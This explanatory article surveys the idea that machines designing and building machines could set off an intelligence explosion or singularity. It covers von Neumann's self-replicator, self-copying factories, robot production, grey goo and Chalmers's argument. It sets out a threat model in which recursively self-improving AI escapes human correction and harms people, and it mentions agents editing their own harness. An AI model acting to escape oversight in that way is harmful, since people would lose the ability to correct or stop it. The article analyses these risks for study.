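# Could machines that build machines bring about a technological singularity?

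## What "machines building machines" and "singularity" mean

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which technology changes too fast for people to foresee or steer it. The idea starts from the possibility that machines could do the work of designing machines, which people do now. If a machine could design a better machine than its makers could, and the new machine could do the same, each round of progress might come sooner than the last. Some writers expect this process to lead to abundance, while others expect it to lead to human extinction. Many doubt that it would get far or even start.

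For most of its history, the question was discussed mainly by essayists and science-fiction writers. AI companies now discuss it as a practical matter. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that the company delegates a growing share of its AI development to AI systems. The essay adds that this could eventually lead to a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, but that this has not happened yet and is not inevitable.

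### Four kinds of machine that build

A lathe spins a piece of wood or metal against a cutting tool to make a table leg, or a screw for another lathe. Machines have built machine parts in this sense since the industrial revolution. People don't fear a singularity from this because cutting screws does not improve the lathe, and a person decides what it cuts.

A self-replicating machine makes a working copy of itself, including the ability to copy. No everyday machine is a clean example; a photocopier, for instance, can't make another photocopier. The nearest thing is a computer worm, a program that sends copies of itself from one computer to the next, but it depends on computers that somebody else built. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) makes the same point about copying a file, where the operating system does the work and the file supplies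 only its contents. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann began to work out what a machine would need to copy itself without outside help.

Machines can also help design better machines. Chip makers use software to lay out the circuits of their next processors, which then run the layout software faster. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists several cases from AI research, including a system that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices (grids of numbers, whose multiplication takes up much of the computing in modern AI) and systems that help write the code of their successors. He calls them minor examples of partial automation.

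Lastly, a machine can change its own design. An AI coding assistant does this in a small way when it makes a mistake and then adds a warning to the file of instructions it reads before every job. Such changes need not be improvements. Some computer viruses rewrite their own code each time they spread, only so that antivirus software does not recognise them.

The singularity argument depends on machines designing better machines that are also better at designing. Whether the designer edits its own files or builds a separate successor matters much less, and Ord counts both as self-improvement. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise takes the "self" in "self-improvement" to mean only that the process feeds back into itself. Self-copying plays a supporting role, since a program that can do research could run as thousands of copies at once, which adds researchers without making any of them smarter.

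### Butler, Good and Vinge

Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, wrote about this fear four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species*. His letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius", appeared in The Press of Christchurch on 13 June 1863. It describes machines as a new kingdom of life that evolves much faster than plants and animals do, and in which usefulness to people takes the place of natural selection. Butler noted that machinery was already "begetting machinery", but he thought machines would long depend on people to feed, repair and reproduce them. He was still certain that machines would one day rule the world, and he expected them to treat people about as well as people treat horses and dogs. The letter ends by calling for "war to the death" against every machine, though it is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant it.

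Butler's machines improve because people keep improving them. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a good enough machine could instead be put to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then follow. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good gave the process the name it still has, the intelligence explosion, and claimed that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He thought it more likely than not that one would exist before 2000, which proved wrong.

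Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity". By his own account in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he first used "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He first used it in print in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, where he compared the arrival of intelligences greater than our own to the centre of a black hole, which no outside observer can see into. He argued that no one, novelists included, can predict what a world run by minds greater than their own would be like.

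A decade later, Vinge (1993) turned the image into a forecast in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it: computers that become "awake", large networks that do the same, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He expected superhuman intelligence to then drive progress, including the creation of even greater intelligence in even less time.

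Vinge distinguished his use of "singularity" from an earlier one. In the 1950s, von Neumann spoke of technology approaching "some essential singularity", which Vinge took to mean ordinary progress that had become very fast. Vinge thought a singularity required superhuman minds, and that without them progress would bring only "a glut of technical riches". He also wrote that if engineers could not automate increasingly complex design work, the singularity would not happen. Hardware progress would level off, and the result would be a golden age that was also an end of progress.

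People today often use the term more loosely. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", while describing a continuous exponential curve with no single tipping point. His usage is closer to von Neumann's idea than to Vinge's.

### Singularity, intelligence explosion, recursive self-improvement

Writers often use these terms interchangeably. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, for instance, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues present "technological singularity" as a later name for Good's intelligence explosion. Zhang and colleagues more usefully distinguish the terms as an end state, the process that leads to it and the mechanism that drives the process.

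The mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves an AI system in a way that also makes the system better at making the next improvement. An intelligence explosion is the process in which machines design better machines, which then design even better ones, faster each time. The singularity is the point at which people can no longer foresee or steer what follows.

Usage varies most for recursive self-improvement, and the choice of definition can determine whether it is already happening. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that develops its successor fully autonomously, and so can say that nobody has reached it. Ord applies it even where people still do almost all of the work and the gains soon die out, and by that definition it has been going on for years. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) found the usage so inconsistent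 that they built their economic model around a different term, "self-sustaining acceleration", which means that AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power for training.

Some of the modelling literature also uses "singularity" in a mathematical sense. Suppose that an AI system takes twelve months to build its successor, the successor takes six months to build the next, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many generations then fit into two years. If each adds the same fixed improvement, a graph of capability climbs towards a vertical line at the end of the second year. Ord shows that such a curve is possible only if the time per generation shrinks towards zero. If every generation needs at least, say, a month for a training run, capability can still grow faster than any exponential,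 but it can't become infinite in a finite time. He doesn't think anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The equation describes the process only until some factor it leaves out becomes dominant.

Each of the three can occur without the others. Growth can speed up without self-improving machines. The economist Michael Kremer, whose 1993 work Ord recounts, found that the growth rate of the human population rose over the last million years roughly in proportion to its size. AI is a more recent example of fast growth under human direction. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. People wrote all of the code for roughly the first half of that period.

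Self-improvement can also level off. Suppose a system raises its own score on some test by 10 points, the improved version adds another 5, the next adds 2.5, and so on. Each version is a better engineer than the last, but the difficulty of finding further improvements grows faster than the system's ability to find them, and the total gain never passes 20 points. Zhang and colleagues report that gains also stop after a few rounds with Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which a language model criticises and rewrites its own answers. This is weak evidence about recursive self-improvement, since Self-Refine changes only the answers, not the model. Zhang and colleagues also judge that no deployed system has yet convincingly improved its own capacity to improve.

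An intelligence explosion might leave the wider world largely unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues consider the case in which AI systems improve quickly at the narrow skills that AI research requires while their broader, economically useful abilities lag behind. Conversely, Vinge's biological route would lead to a singularity through better human brains, without any machine designing another.

### How machine learning works

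Nearly all the systems in this debate come from machine learning, where a model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text or images as numbers and outputs other numbers, which depend on adjustable values called weights, often billions of them. A computer sets these weights during training. It runs the model on examples, scores the output against an objective, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score, then repeats the process a vast number of times.

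A language model is usually trained first to predict the next word of a text. A later stage uses problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, whose answers can be tested by an automatic check, meaning a test that a computer can run without human judgement. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) explains that the model produces text that leads to an answer, and when the answer is right, training makes that kind of text more likely in future.

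The objective is what the training procedure rewards, and the finished model may not pursue it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that training a system with a reward does not establish that the system maximises that reward once in use. Developers therefore have to measure what a model does, commonly with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Salvaggio complains that benchmarks can assess only the kinds of problem that fit on a test.

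An agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools over many steps towards a goal it was given, rather than answering one question and stopping. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) describe an agent as a model inside a loop. The model reads a file or an error message, chooses an action such as running a program, observes the result and continues until a stopping rule applies. They call the model's instructions, tools and memory the harness. An agent can edit its own harness, which they regard as the most concrete form of an AI system rewriting itself.

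Ordinary training improves a model's weights but doesn't change the training procedure, so a model can become much better at chess or translation without becoming any better at making models. Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish bounded self-refinement, where a system improves against a fixed outside standard, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, where the system also changes the standard or the way it improves. Nearly all of the 1,250 research papers they surveyed are about bounded self-refinement.

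### The scenario as a chain of claims

The fear of a runaway singularity joins four claims:

1. Machines can build machines. AI systems can do the work of designing better AI systems, and perhaps of making the hardware they run on, with little or no human help.
2. The gains compound. Each improvement makes the next one larger or quicker to find, and the process does not fade early.
3. The result escapes control. People can no longer correct or stop the systems that come out of it.
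4. It harms people, whether through hostility, indifference or accident.

A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. Butler was sure that machines would become supreme but expected them to be kind masters, because they would need human servants. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that every step on a path to catastrophe requires its own argument, since evidence for one step does not carry over to the rest. Someone who gives each of the four claims an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about a 41 per cent chance.

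That figure would cover only this route to harm. Even without a machine that improves itself, people can misuse an AI system that works as intended, and competition can push companies to release systems before they are safe.

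## Machines that make copies of themselves, and automated factories

Building a machine includes both designing it and making it. An AI system that improved its own design would still need chips, a building and electricity, all of which people and their factories supply for now. Engineers have long asked how much of this work machines could take over. The question began with an argument about whether a machine could copy itself at all.

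### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

Two old objections made self-copying machines look impossible. The first is that a machine can only make something simpler than itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a NASA summer study, calls this "necessary degeneracy". An assembly line, for example, makes cars, which can't make another assembly line. The second objection is that a machine that copies itself needs a description of itself, and because the description is part of the machine, it has to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

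Von Neumann answered both in lectures he gave in 1948 and 1949. He imagined a machine with an arm and a memory tape, surrounded by a "sea" of spare parts. It has four components:

- The constructor reads a description of a machine from a tape and builds that machine. It picks up a part, checks whether the tape calls for it, throws it back if not, and joins the right parts together.
- The copier duplicates any tape without acting on its contents.
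- The controller switches the other two on and off in the right order.
- The description is a tape that specifies the constructor, the copier and the controller. It does not specify itself.

To reproduce the whole machine, the controller first feeds the description to the constructor, which builds a new constructor, copier and controller. The new machine is complete except that its tape is blank. The controller then feeds the same description to the copier, which copies it onto the blank tape. Finally, the controller switches on the new machine, which can then repeat the process.

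So the machine uses its description twice, first as instructions to follow and then as a pattern to copy. This removes the endless regress. If the constructor had to build the tape as well, the tape would need to describe itself. The copier needs no such description because it can copy the tape without interpreting it, as a photocopier copies a page. Living cells do much the same with their DNA, which they read to make proteins and copy separately when they divide. Von Neumann worked out this scheme before Watson and Crick found the structure of DNA in 1953.

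The design also answers the objection that a machine can only make things simpler than itself. A general constructor builds whatever its tape describes, so with a long enough tape and enough parts, it can build something more complicated than itself. Cars can't build an assembly line because they contain no constructor.

Von Neumann showed that a machine's copy need not be worse than its parent, but he did not show where a better description would come from, which matters for the singularity argument. Freitas and Gilbreath note that he largely did not address whether a line of machines could become more efficient or more capable over the generations.

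He also found the sea of parts hard to treat with mathematical rigour. At the suggestion of the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, he moved the problem to an endless checkerboard, in which each square is in one of 29 states and changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. There he could prove that a self-copying pattern exists. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) cites an old estimate that the physical version would need at least 32,000 parts, plus a tape holding 150,000 bits, about 19 kilobytes. William Stevens later designed a self-copying machine for a simulated world with movable parts and conservation of matter. It has 59,504 parts, and 83 per cent of them are memory.

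Von Neumann knew that the choice of parts could make the problem of self-replication trivial. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot. Any claim that a machine copies itself therefore depends on what the machine gets from outside.

### Closure

Closure is the share of its own parts, energy and instructions that a production system can supply for itself. Freitas and Merkle treat the three separately. A system has parts closure if it can make every one of its parts. It has energy closure if it can generate enough power, in the right forms, to build a copy of itself, and information closure if it can direct all the work without outside programs or supervisors. A system with full closure still takes in ore and sunlight, but it collects them itself.

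A factory that copies itself must do more than make every kind of part. The NASA team also asked whether it could make enough of each part, and make them fast enough. Filling a gap usually means adding a machine, and that machine's parts must also be made.

Freitas and Merkle offer the factories of the United States, taken together, as proof that full closure of parts is possible, since those factories came from other factories. They count a system as self-replicating even if people control it. That definition is reasonable for a study of manufacturing, but it leaves out closure of information, which a runaway process would need. A country's industry gets that information partly from the millions of people who know how to run it.

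Smaller systems also can't make all their own parts. Several studies of manufacturing in space concluded that a system could make 90 to 96 per cent of what it needed. Engineers call the rest "vitamin parts", because people need vitamin C but can't make it themselves. These are typically electronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which weigh little and are hard to make.

A few per cent sounds harmless, but it can change the whole pattern of growth. Suppose a machine weighs one tonne and can copy itself in a year, except for 4 per cent of its mass. Each copy then needs 40 kilograms from outside. If suppliers deliver 4 tonnes of these parts a year, that is enough for 100 new machines, however many machines are waiting to build them. Starting with ten machines, and ignoring any stockpile from the early years, the numbers look like this:

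| Year | Machines with unlimited outside parts | Machines with 4 tonnes of outside parts a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 160 | 160 |
| 5 | 320 | 260 |
| 6 | 640 | 360 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 760 |

For the first four years the limit has no effect, and the population grows exponentially. After that it grows by 100 machines a year. Cutting the outside share from 4 per cent to 1 per cent raises the limit to 400 machines a year, but growth is still linear. It becomes exponential again only if the machines can also make the missing parts, or if the outside supply grows as fast as the population.

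### Plans for a self-copying factory

The most detailed plan came from the 1980 NASA summer study. The team proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon and letting it grow. Paving robots would melt lunar soil into slabs for the floor. Mining robots would dig a ring-shaped pit around the site, and chemical plants would separate the soil into useful materials. Under a roof of solar cells, other machines would make parts from these materials and assemble them into more machinery. According to Freitas and Merkle, the seed would be 120 metres across, draw 1.7 megawatts and replicate in one year. If it doubled every year, it would be about a thousand times as large after ten years.

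The team aimed for a factory that could make all its own parts, including computer chips, and supply all its own energy. It set aside 7 of the 100 tons for a chip plant. The factory did not have to supply all its own information, since people on Earth could direct the work. The scarcest element was chlorine, which was needed to extract aluminium but is nearly absent from lunar soil.

Nobody has built the factory. The team assumed its one-year replication time, partly because earlier studies and public discussions had used similar figures.

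In 2012 the NASA researcher Philip Metzger and colleagues proposed an easier start. In *Bootstrapping Space Industry*, they estimate that 12 tonnes of equipment, landed on the Moon over about 20 years, could be enough. Operators would at first control the machines remotely and ship in whatever the machines could not make. Each generation would make a larger share of the next, with the aim of reaching full closure while outside supply was still affordable.

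The machines built so far are far more modest. Freitas and Merkle report that laboratories have made small self-copying machines from LEGO components. These come close to the robot with the fuse. RepRap, a project that Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath in 2005, produced a 3D printer that prints parts for more printers. The first version, from 2008, could print about half of its own parts, not counting nuts and bolts. Owners buy the motors and electronics and assemble the printer by hand.

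A group of about a dozen different ordinary machine tools can make nearly all of each other's parts if a machinist runs them. The engineer Carl Feynman based his "Autofac" on this. It is a metal box, one metre on each side, that holds robot arms and miniature machine tools. An AI system in a distant data centre would do the machinist's thinking and ask people for help when it got stuck.

Feynman estimated that a machinist would need about a year to build all the machines in a machine shop. The Autofac's tools are a fifth of the normal size, so they work five times faster, and its robots work four times as many hours because they run around the clock. He doubled the time because robots are clumsy, which gives a fifth of a quarter of two years, or about five weeks per copy. At that rate, one Autofac would become about a thousand in a year and about a billion in three years.

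Steel makes up 92 per cent of the material by weight, and lubricant and cutting fluid another 6 per cent. The last 2 per cent includes the electronics, which come from outside in a "starter pack" of about one kilogram. A billion Autofacs would need a million tonnes of starter packs, and the supply would have to double every five weeks along with the machines. Feynman recognised that the packs had to become cheaper, but his plan does not show how ordinary factories could expand that fast.

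Machinists and engineers who read the design raised more immediate problems. Cutting tools wear out, and modern shops use carbide tools that an Autofac could not make. Feynman replied that hardened steel can cut softer steel, as it did a century ago. Others asked whether each copy would be slightly less precise than the last, and Feynman pointed to eighteenth- and nineteenth-century methods for making precise tools with less precise ones. Another critic argued that industry uses plastics and carbide because they are cheaper, so a factory that avoids them would struggle to compete with the rest of the economy.

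The strongest evidence against quick success came from an engineer whose former employer had spent more than a decade trying to fully automate its machining. The equipment often ran for six hours or more unattended, but people still had to step in. Changing worn cutting inserts and pulling out tangles of metal shavings are easy for a machinist but hard to automate. Feynman himself expects the Autofac to take many years of effort.

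### Robots that build robots

Some factories already run for long periods without staff, which engineers call "lights-out" manufacturing. The usual example is FANUC, a Japanese company that uses its own robot arms to make more robot arms. According to press accounts from the 2000s, its line ran unattended for up to 30 days at a time. People still design the products, set up the line, bring in parts and repair what breaks.

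This has not led to runaway growth in the production of robot arms. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) puts world output in 2025 at about 570,000 arms, doubling about every eight years. The market for arms is mature, and a company has no reason to have robots build arms that nobody will buy.

Humanoid robots are the newer case. The Chinese company UBTECH opened a plant in Liuzhou on 12 September 2026, with a planned capacity of more than 10,000 robots a year and one finished robot about every ten minutes. MixNews points out in *Роботы делают роботов* ("Robots make robots", 2026) that each robot takes longer than ten minutes to build, since many are on the line at once. At one every ten minutes, 10,000 robots would take about 1,670 hours, or roughly a year of single shifts. The plant has yet to show that it can keep up this pace.

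Kanchwala (2026) reports in *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* that UBTECH's robots help with manufacturing, testing and storage, while digital systems from Siemens manage production. People work alongside the robots, and MixNews says UBTECH has not disclosed how much of the work the robots do on their own. It may not be much, since UBTECH said in January 2026 that its latest model was at most half as efficient as a human worker, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China.

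Humanoids in car factories also have narrow jobs. For ten months of 2025, a robot from the American company Figure picked up metal parts and put them in place for welding at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Hyundai plans to make 30,000 humanoids a year by 2028 but does not expect them to assemble vehicle components until 2030, according to *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* (Axios, 2026).

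So far, "robots building robots" falls well short of closure, because most of a robot's parts come from other companies. A humanoid has over 1,000 parts, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing Welcomes Its First Pilot-Scale Test Platform for Humanoid Robots* (2026). *The factory that built your iPhone is now building the robot* (The Next Web, 2026) describes how China's humanoid makers use suppliers that already serve the phone industry. Final assembly can be quick by comparison. A pilot line in Shenzhen assembles a small research robot in two hours, according to China Daily's *Shenzhen launches first humanoid robot production line* (2026). Even if robots did all of the assembly, they would be far from reproducing themselves, because they would still depend on other companies for most of their parts.

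Denain and Rivière estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They warn against extending this trend, because the numbers are still tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. High-precision reducers, the sets of gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb, are the part most likely to run short. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and the world's entire supply of suitable reducers would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year.

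They also estimated that making ten million humanoids a year with ordinary human labour would require factories with about as much floor space as 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. It would take about 40,000 people to build the factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

### Forecasts of an industrial explosion

If AI systems and robots could do all of that work, factories and robots might multiply together. In *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay for the research group Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect this to happen in stages. AI systems would first direct human workers and make them far more productive. Robots would then replace the workers, and the stock of robots and factories could double about once a year with current physical technology. Much later, tiny machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. This last estimate relies on how fast living things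 reproduce. One reader objected that evolution may not have found the fastest possible design, so the speeds seen in biology are achievable but not necessarily the maximum.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure for robots and factories using a different method. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.) Binder took the US government's 2017 tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and replaced human labour with robots and computers. He then calculated the fastest this economy could grow if it put everything it made into building more of itself. The method for finding this maximum rate also comes from von Neumann.

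An economy with human workers can't do this, because new factories would have nobody to run them. Binder estimates that a robot costing $30,000, working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour, would pay for itself in six weeks. His figures change with the assumptions:

| Forecast | Doubling time | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar, robot factories | About a year | Current physical technology, no human labour |
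| Davidson and Hadshar, tiny machines | Days or weeks | Technology that does not exist yet |
| Binder, main estimate | About a year | 2017 production methods, all output reinvested |
| Binder, half consumed | 20 months | Half of output goes to people |
| Binder, no fossil fuels | Nearer two years | Solar panels, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs |
| Binder, improved methods | Four to eight months | Production redesigned for robots, cheapest known methods |

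The last estimate comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's longer series, where he calls its ingredients a "grab bag", each with its own uncertainty. All the estimates are for an economy that is already automated. Binder expects the first doubling of total output to take several years when starting from today's economy, which has few robots and not enough machine tools. He also accepts that current AI is not close to what he assumes, and says he has failed to automate his own job.

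Binder notes in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that most economists expect far less from AI, at best a few percentage points of growth. The disagreement is mostly about whether AI will be able to do nearly all human work, including physical work. Binder's calculation assumes that it will, so it can't settle the question.

Binder also considers what would happen if people still had to do one task in twenty. Workers freed from the other nineteen could move over to it, he argues, and production could grow 20-fold, a little over four doublings, before it ran short of workers. People would limit growth here as the vitamin part did in the example of the one-tonne machines. Binder thinks engineers would probably have automated the remaining tasks by then, but the history of machining suggests that the last few can take a long time to automate.

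In *Toward deep automation*, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, calls factories full of humanoids building humanoids neither credible nor realistic, because the robots are expensive, clumsy and slow. One robot hand cost €110,000 in 2022. Mass production mostly uses simple machines that each repeat a single motion. If such a machine costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, a line of them produces a thousand times as much for the same money.

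But somebody has to design all those special machines. Drexler expects AI to do more and more of this design work, with computer-controlled machine tools making the parts. He calls the result deep automation, in which machines take over the work of automating production. Assembling a one-off machine would still require human-like skill, but he considers this the least important task to automate because it is rarely needed. People could keep doing it while production costs fell steeply.

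Drexler gives no doubling time, and his argument does not rule out a fast one. Binder also expects most factory robots to look nothing like people. They differ mainly over the work that people would still have to do. Drexler describes abundance, which is possible even if some of that work remains, but a process that keeps doubling would eventually run short of people to do it.

### Chips, memory and electricity

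Chip plants are the hardest part of an industrial system to copy on a small scale. Many tons of equipment produce a few ounces of chips, and Freitas and Merkle put the ratio of equipment to product at roughly 35,000 to one. Microelectronics therefore top every list of vitamin parts. Alex Ellery, an engineer who works on self-replicating machines for the Moon, proposes building control circuits from vacuum tubes instead. Vacuum tubes are much easier to make than chips, but no one could run a modern AI system on them.

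The AI industry relies on very few suppliers for some essential machines and parts. A leading chip plant costs more than ten billion dollars and takes years to build. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest chip patterns. AI chips also need fast memory stacked next to the processor, and nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. New memory plants also take years to build, so supply can't keep up with a sudden rise in demand.

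Binder's tables do not capture this well, because they record spending by industry and can't show that an entire industry depends on one supplier. He finds that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely slow growth, because they make up a small share of total output. But a shortage of parts can limit growth whatever their price. In the example with 4 tonnes of outside parts, the limit would have been 100 machines a year even if the parts had been free.

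Constructing the factory buildings adds a delay. According to Denain and Rivière, a new robot factory could be built in six to nine months in China if cost didn't matter, while similar projects in most Western countries take two years or more. They also note that American production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, faster than any of the yearly doublings above. But those factories could draw on the rest of a large economy for metal, workers and power. The United States had to build its synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, which took four years even with wartime urgency.

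Electricity is the tightest limit on growth in Binder's own calculations. *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares industries by their payback time, which is the time an industry's equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself and everything that went into it. The essential industry with the longest payback time limits how fast all the others can keep growing. If power plants had a payback time of two years, for example, the economy could not keep doubling faster than about every 17 months, however quickly robots could build robots. For a build-out starting from today's economy, Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again.

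These limits slow physical growth but do not necessarily stop it. They apply less directly to AI research, where better software can get more out of existing chips.

### Grey goo

Machines made of molecules would avoid the problem of the heavy chip plant. Freitas and Merkle discuss Drexler's design for an arm of about four million atoms, which nobody has built. If the arm could place a million atoms a second, it would place its own weight in atoms in about four seconds.

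In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined a molecular machine in a bottle of chemicals that copies itself every 1,000 seconds, as does each copy. After ten hours there would be more than 68 billion machines. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, though the chemicals would run out long before then. He also used the name "gray goo" for runaway machines that could spread through the natural world and destroy life. Machines could do this without intelligence or hostility, as long as they could feed on what they found and keep copying themselves.

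The idea took up only two paragraphs and a note in the book, but it became the best-known idea in nanotechnology. *Omni* magazine spread it in November 1986. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy revived the fear in *Wired*, and Freitas published the first detailed calculation of how such machines might consume living matter. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, concluded in 2004 that self-replicating machines were too far off to concern regulators.

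That year Drexler said, "I wish I had never used the term 'gray goo'." He thought it had frightened the public away from useful research that involved no self-copying. In a 2004 paper, he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing does not need free-roaming replicators, which would be complicated and inefficient. A desktop factory with its machines fixed in place could make products from special chemicals that people supply, and it could not work in the wild.

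This safety measure deliberately leaves closure incomplete. A machine that depends on chemicals from a supplier stops when the deliveries stop, while grey goo would have to get its materials and energy from soil, plants and sunlight, and carry all its own instructions. Drexler and Phoenix's argument implies that an accident is much less likely, since nobody would build such a machine by mistake. Someone could still build one on purpose, if it is possible at all, and Drexler came to regard deliberate misuse, especially in weapons, as the more serious danger.

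## The argument that machine designers would set off an intelligence explosion

Grey goo would spread without getting any smarter. The argument for an intelligence explosion concerns machines that do get smarter, because designing a machine takes intelligence and each new machine would have more of it to put into the next. Good made the argument in a few sentences in 1965. In steps, it runs as follows:

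1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. Conclusion: an ultraintelligent machine would set off an intelligence explosion and leave human intelligence far behind.

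Good left step 4 unstated and thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Step 1 is only a definition, so it does not show that anyone can build such a machine. Good expected that designers would first need to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both. He also wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need to make only if it were docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that later writers often drop when they quote him.

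### Chalmers's three premises

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turns Good's sentences into a formal argument. He first closes a gap between steps 3 and 4: a machine that designs better than people do might still be unable to design anything better than itself. But if people designed the machine, and it can design one more intelligent than any that people can design, then it can design one more intelligent than itself.

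He then divides the climb into three premises:

1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person, which he calls AI+.
3. Soon after AI+, there will be AI++, which might be as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He wrote that he would be surprised by human-level AI within thirty years, but he gave it better than even odds of arriving before 2100.

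Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or lack of interest. Chalmers deliberately kept this definition narrow. If it covered everything that could prevent a singularity, he would be claiming only that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it.

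Chalmers has two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, and a close enough simulation of it would behave as intelligently as the original. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do so much faster. He judges intelligence by behaviour alone, which lets him set aside whether such a machine would be conscious.

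The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. He points out that reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Simulating a brain is similar, since a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is a better candidate because people can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. The premise is therefore more likely to hold for the kind of AI that companies now build than for simulated brains.

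### The proportionality premise

The third premise relies on Good's reasoning and on Chalmers's assumption that a designer who is 10 per cent more intelligent can design systems that are 10 per cent more intelligent. If the human designers have an intelligence score of 100 and build a first AI+ that scores 110, that machine can build a successor that scores 121, which can build one that scores 133, and so on. The 49th machine in this line would be over 100 times as intelligent as the human designers.

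Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the gain starts at 10 per cent but halves with each new machine, as in the earlier example of self-improvement that levels off, the scores never reach 122. There is no explosion, even though every machine designs one better than itself, as in Good's fourth step.

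The argument therefore depends mostly on proportionality. Without it, the argument shows only that each machine would be better than the last, and the improvements may become too small to notice after a few generations.

Chalmers needs the premise to hold only for one type of system that people can build, and only for enough generations to reach AI++. In its favour, he argues that small differences in people's design ability seem to make large differences to what they design. For example, Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, while the average person invents nothing important.

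That is thin evidence, because Turing had teachers, colleagues and centuries of mathematics to draw on, so the difference did not all come from his brain. He also designed a computer rather than a more capable version of himself. Chalmers himself regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious of the obstacles that could make proportionality fail. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries on the paper, he said he was mildly disappointed that none had focused on the premise.

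### Whether intelligence is a single quantity

A score of 110 makes sense only if intelligence is a quantity that can rise and fall. *Against the singularity hypothesis* divides any singularity hypothesis into three parts: a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that this growth will cause a break in human history. François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, disputed the first part in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, denying that general intelligence exists. He argued that human intelligence is specialized for being human, just as an octopus's is specialized for being an octopus. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems.

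In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) uses the example of a coin that may be biased. One program always gives heads a 73 per cent chance. Another uses a rule from the mathematician Laplace: after *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives heads a chance of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). That chance is one half before the first flip and five sixths after four heads in a row. If the coin really does land heads 73 per cent of the time, Laplace's rule soon does about as well as the fixed guess. It does much better on coins with a very different bias.

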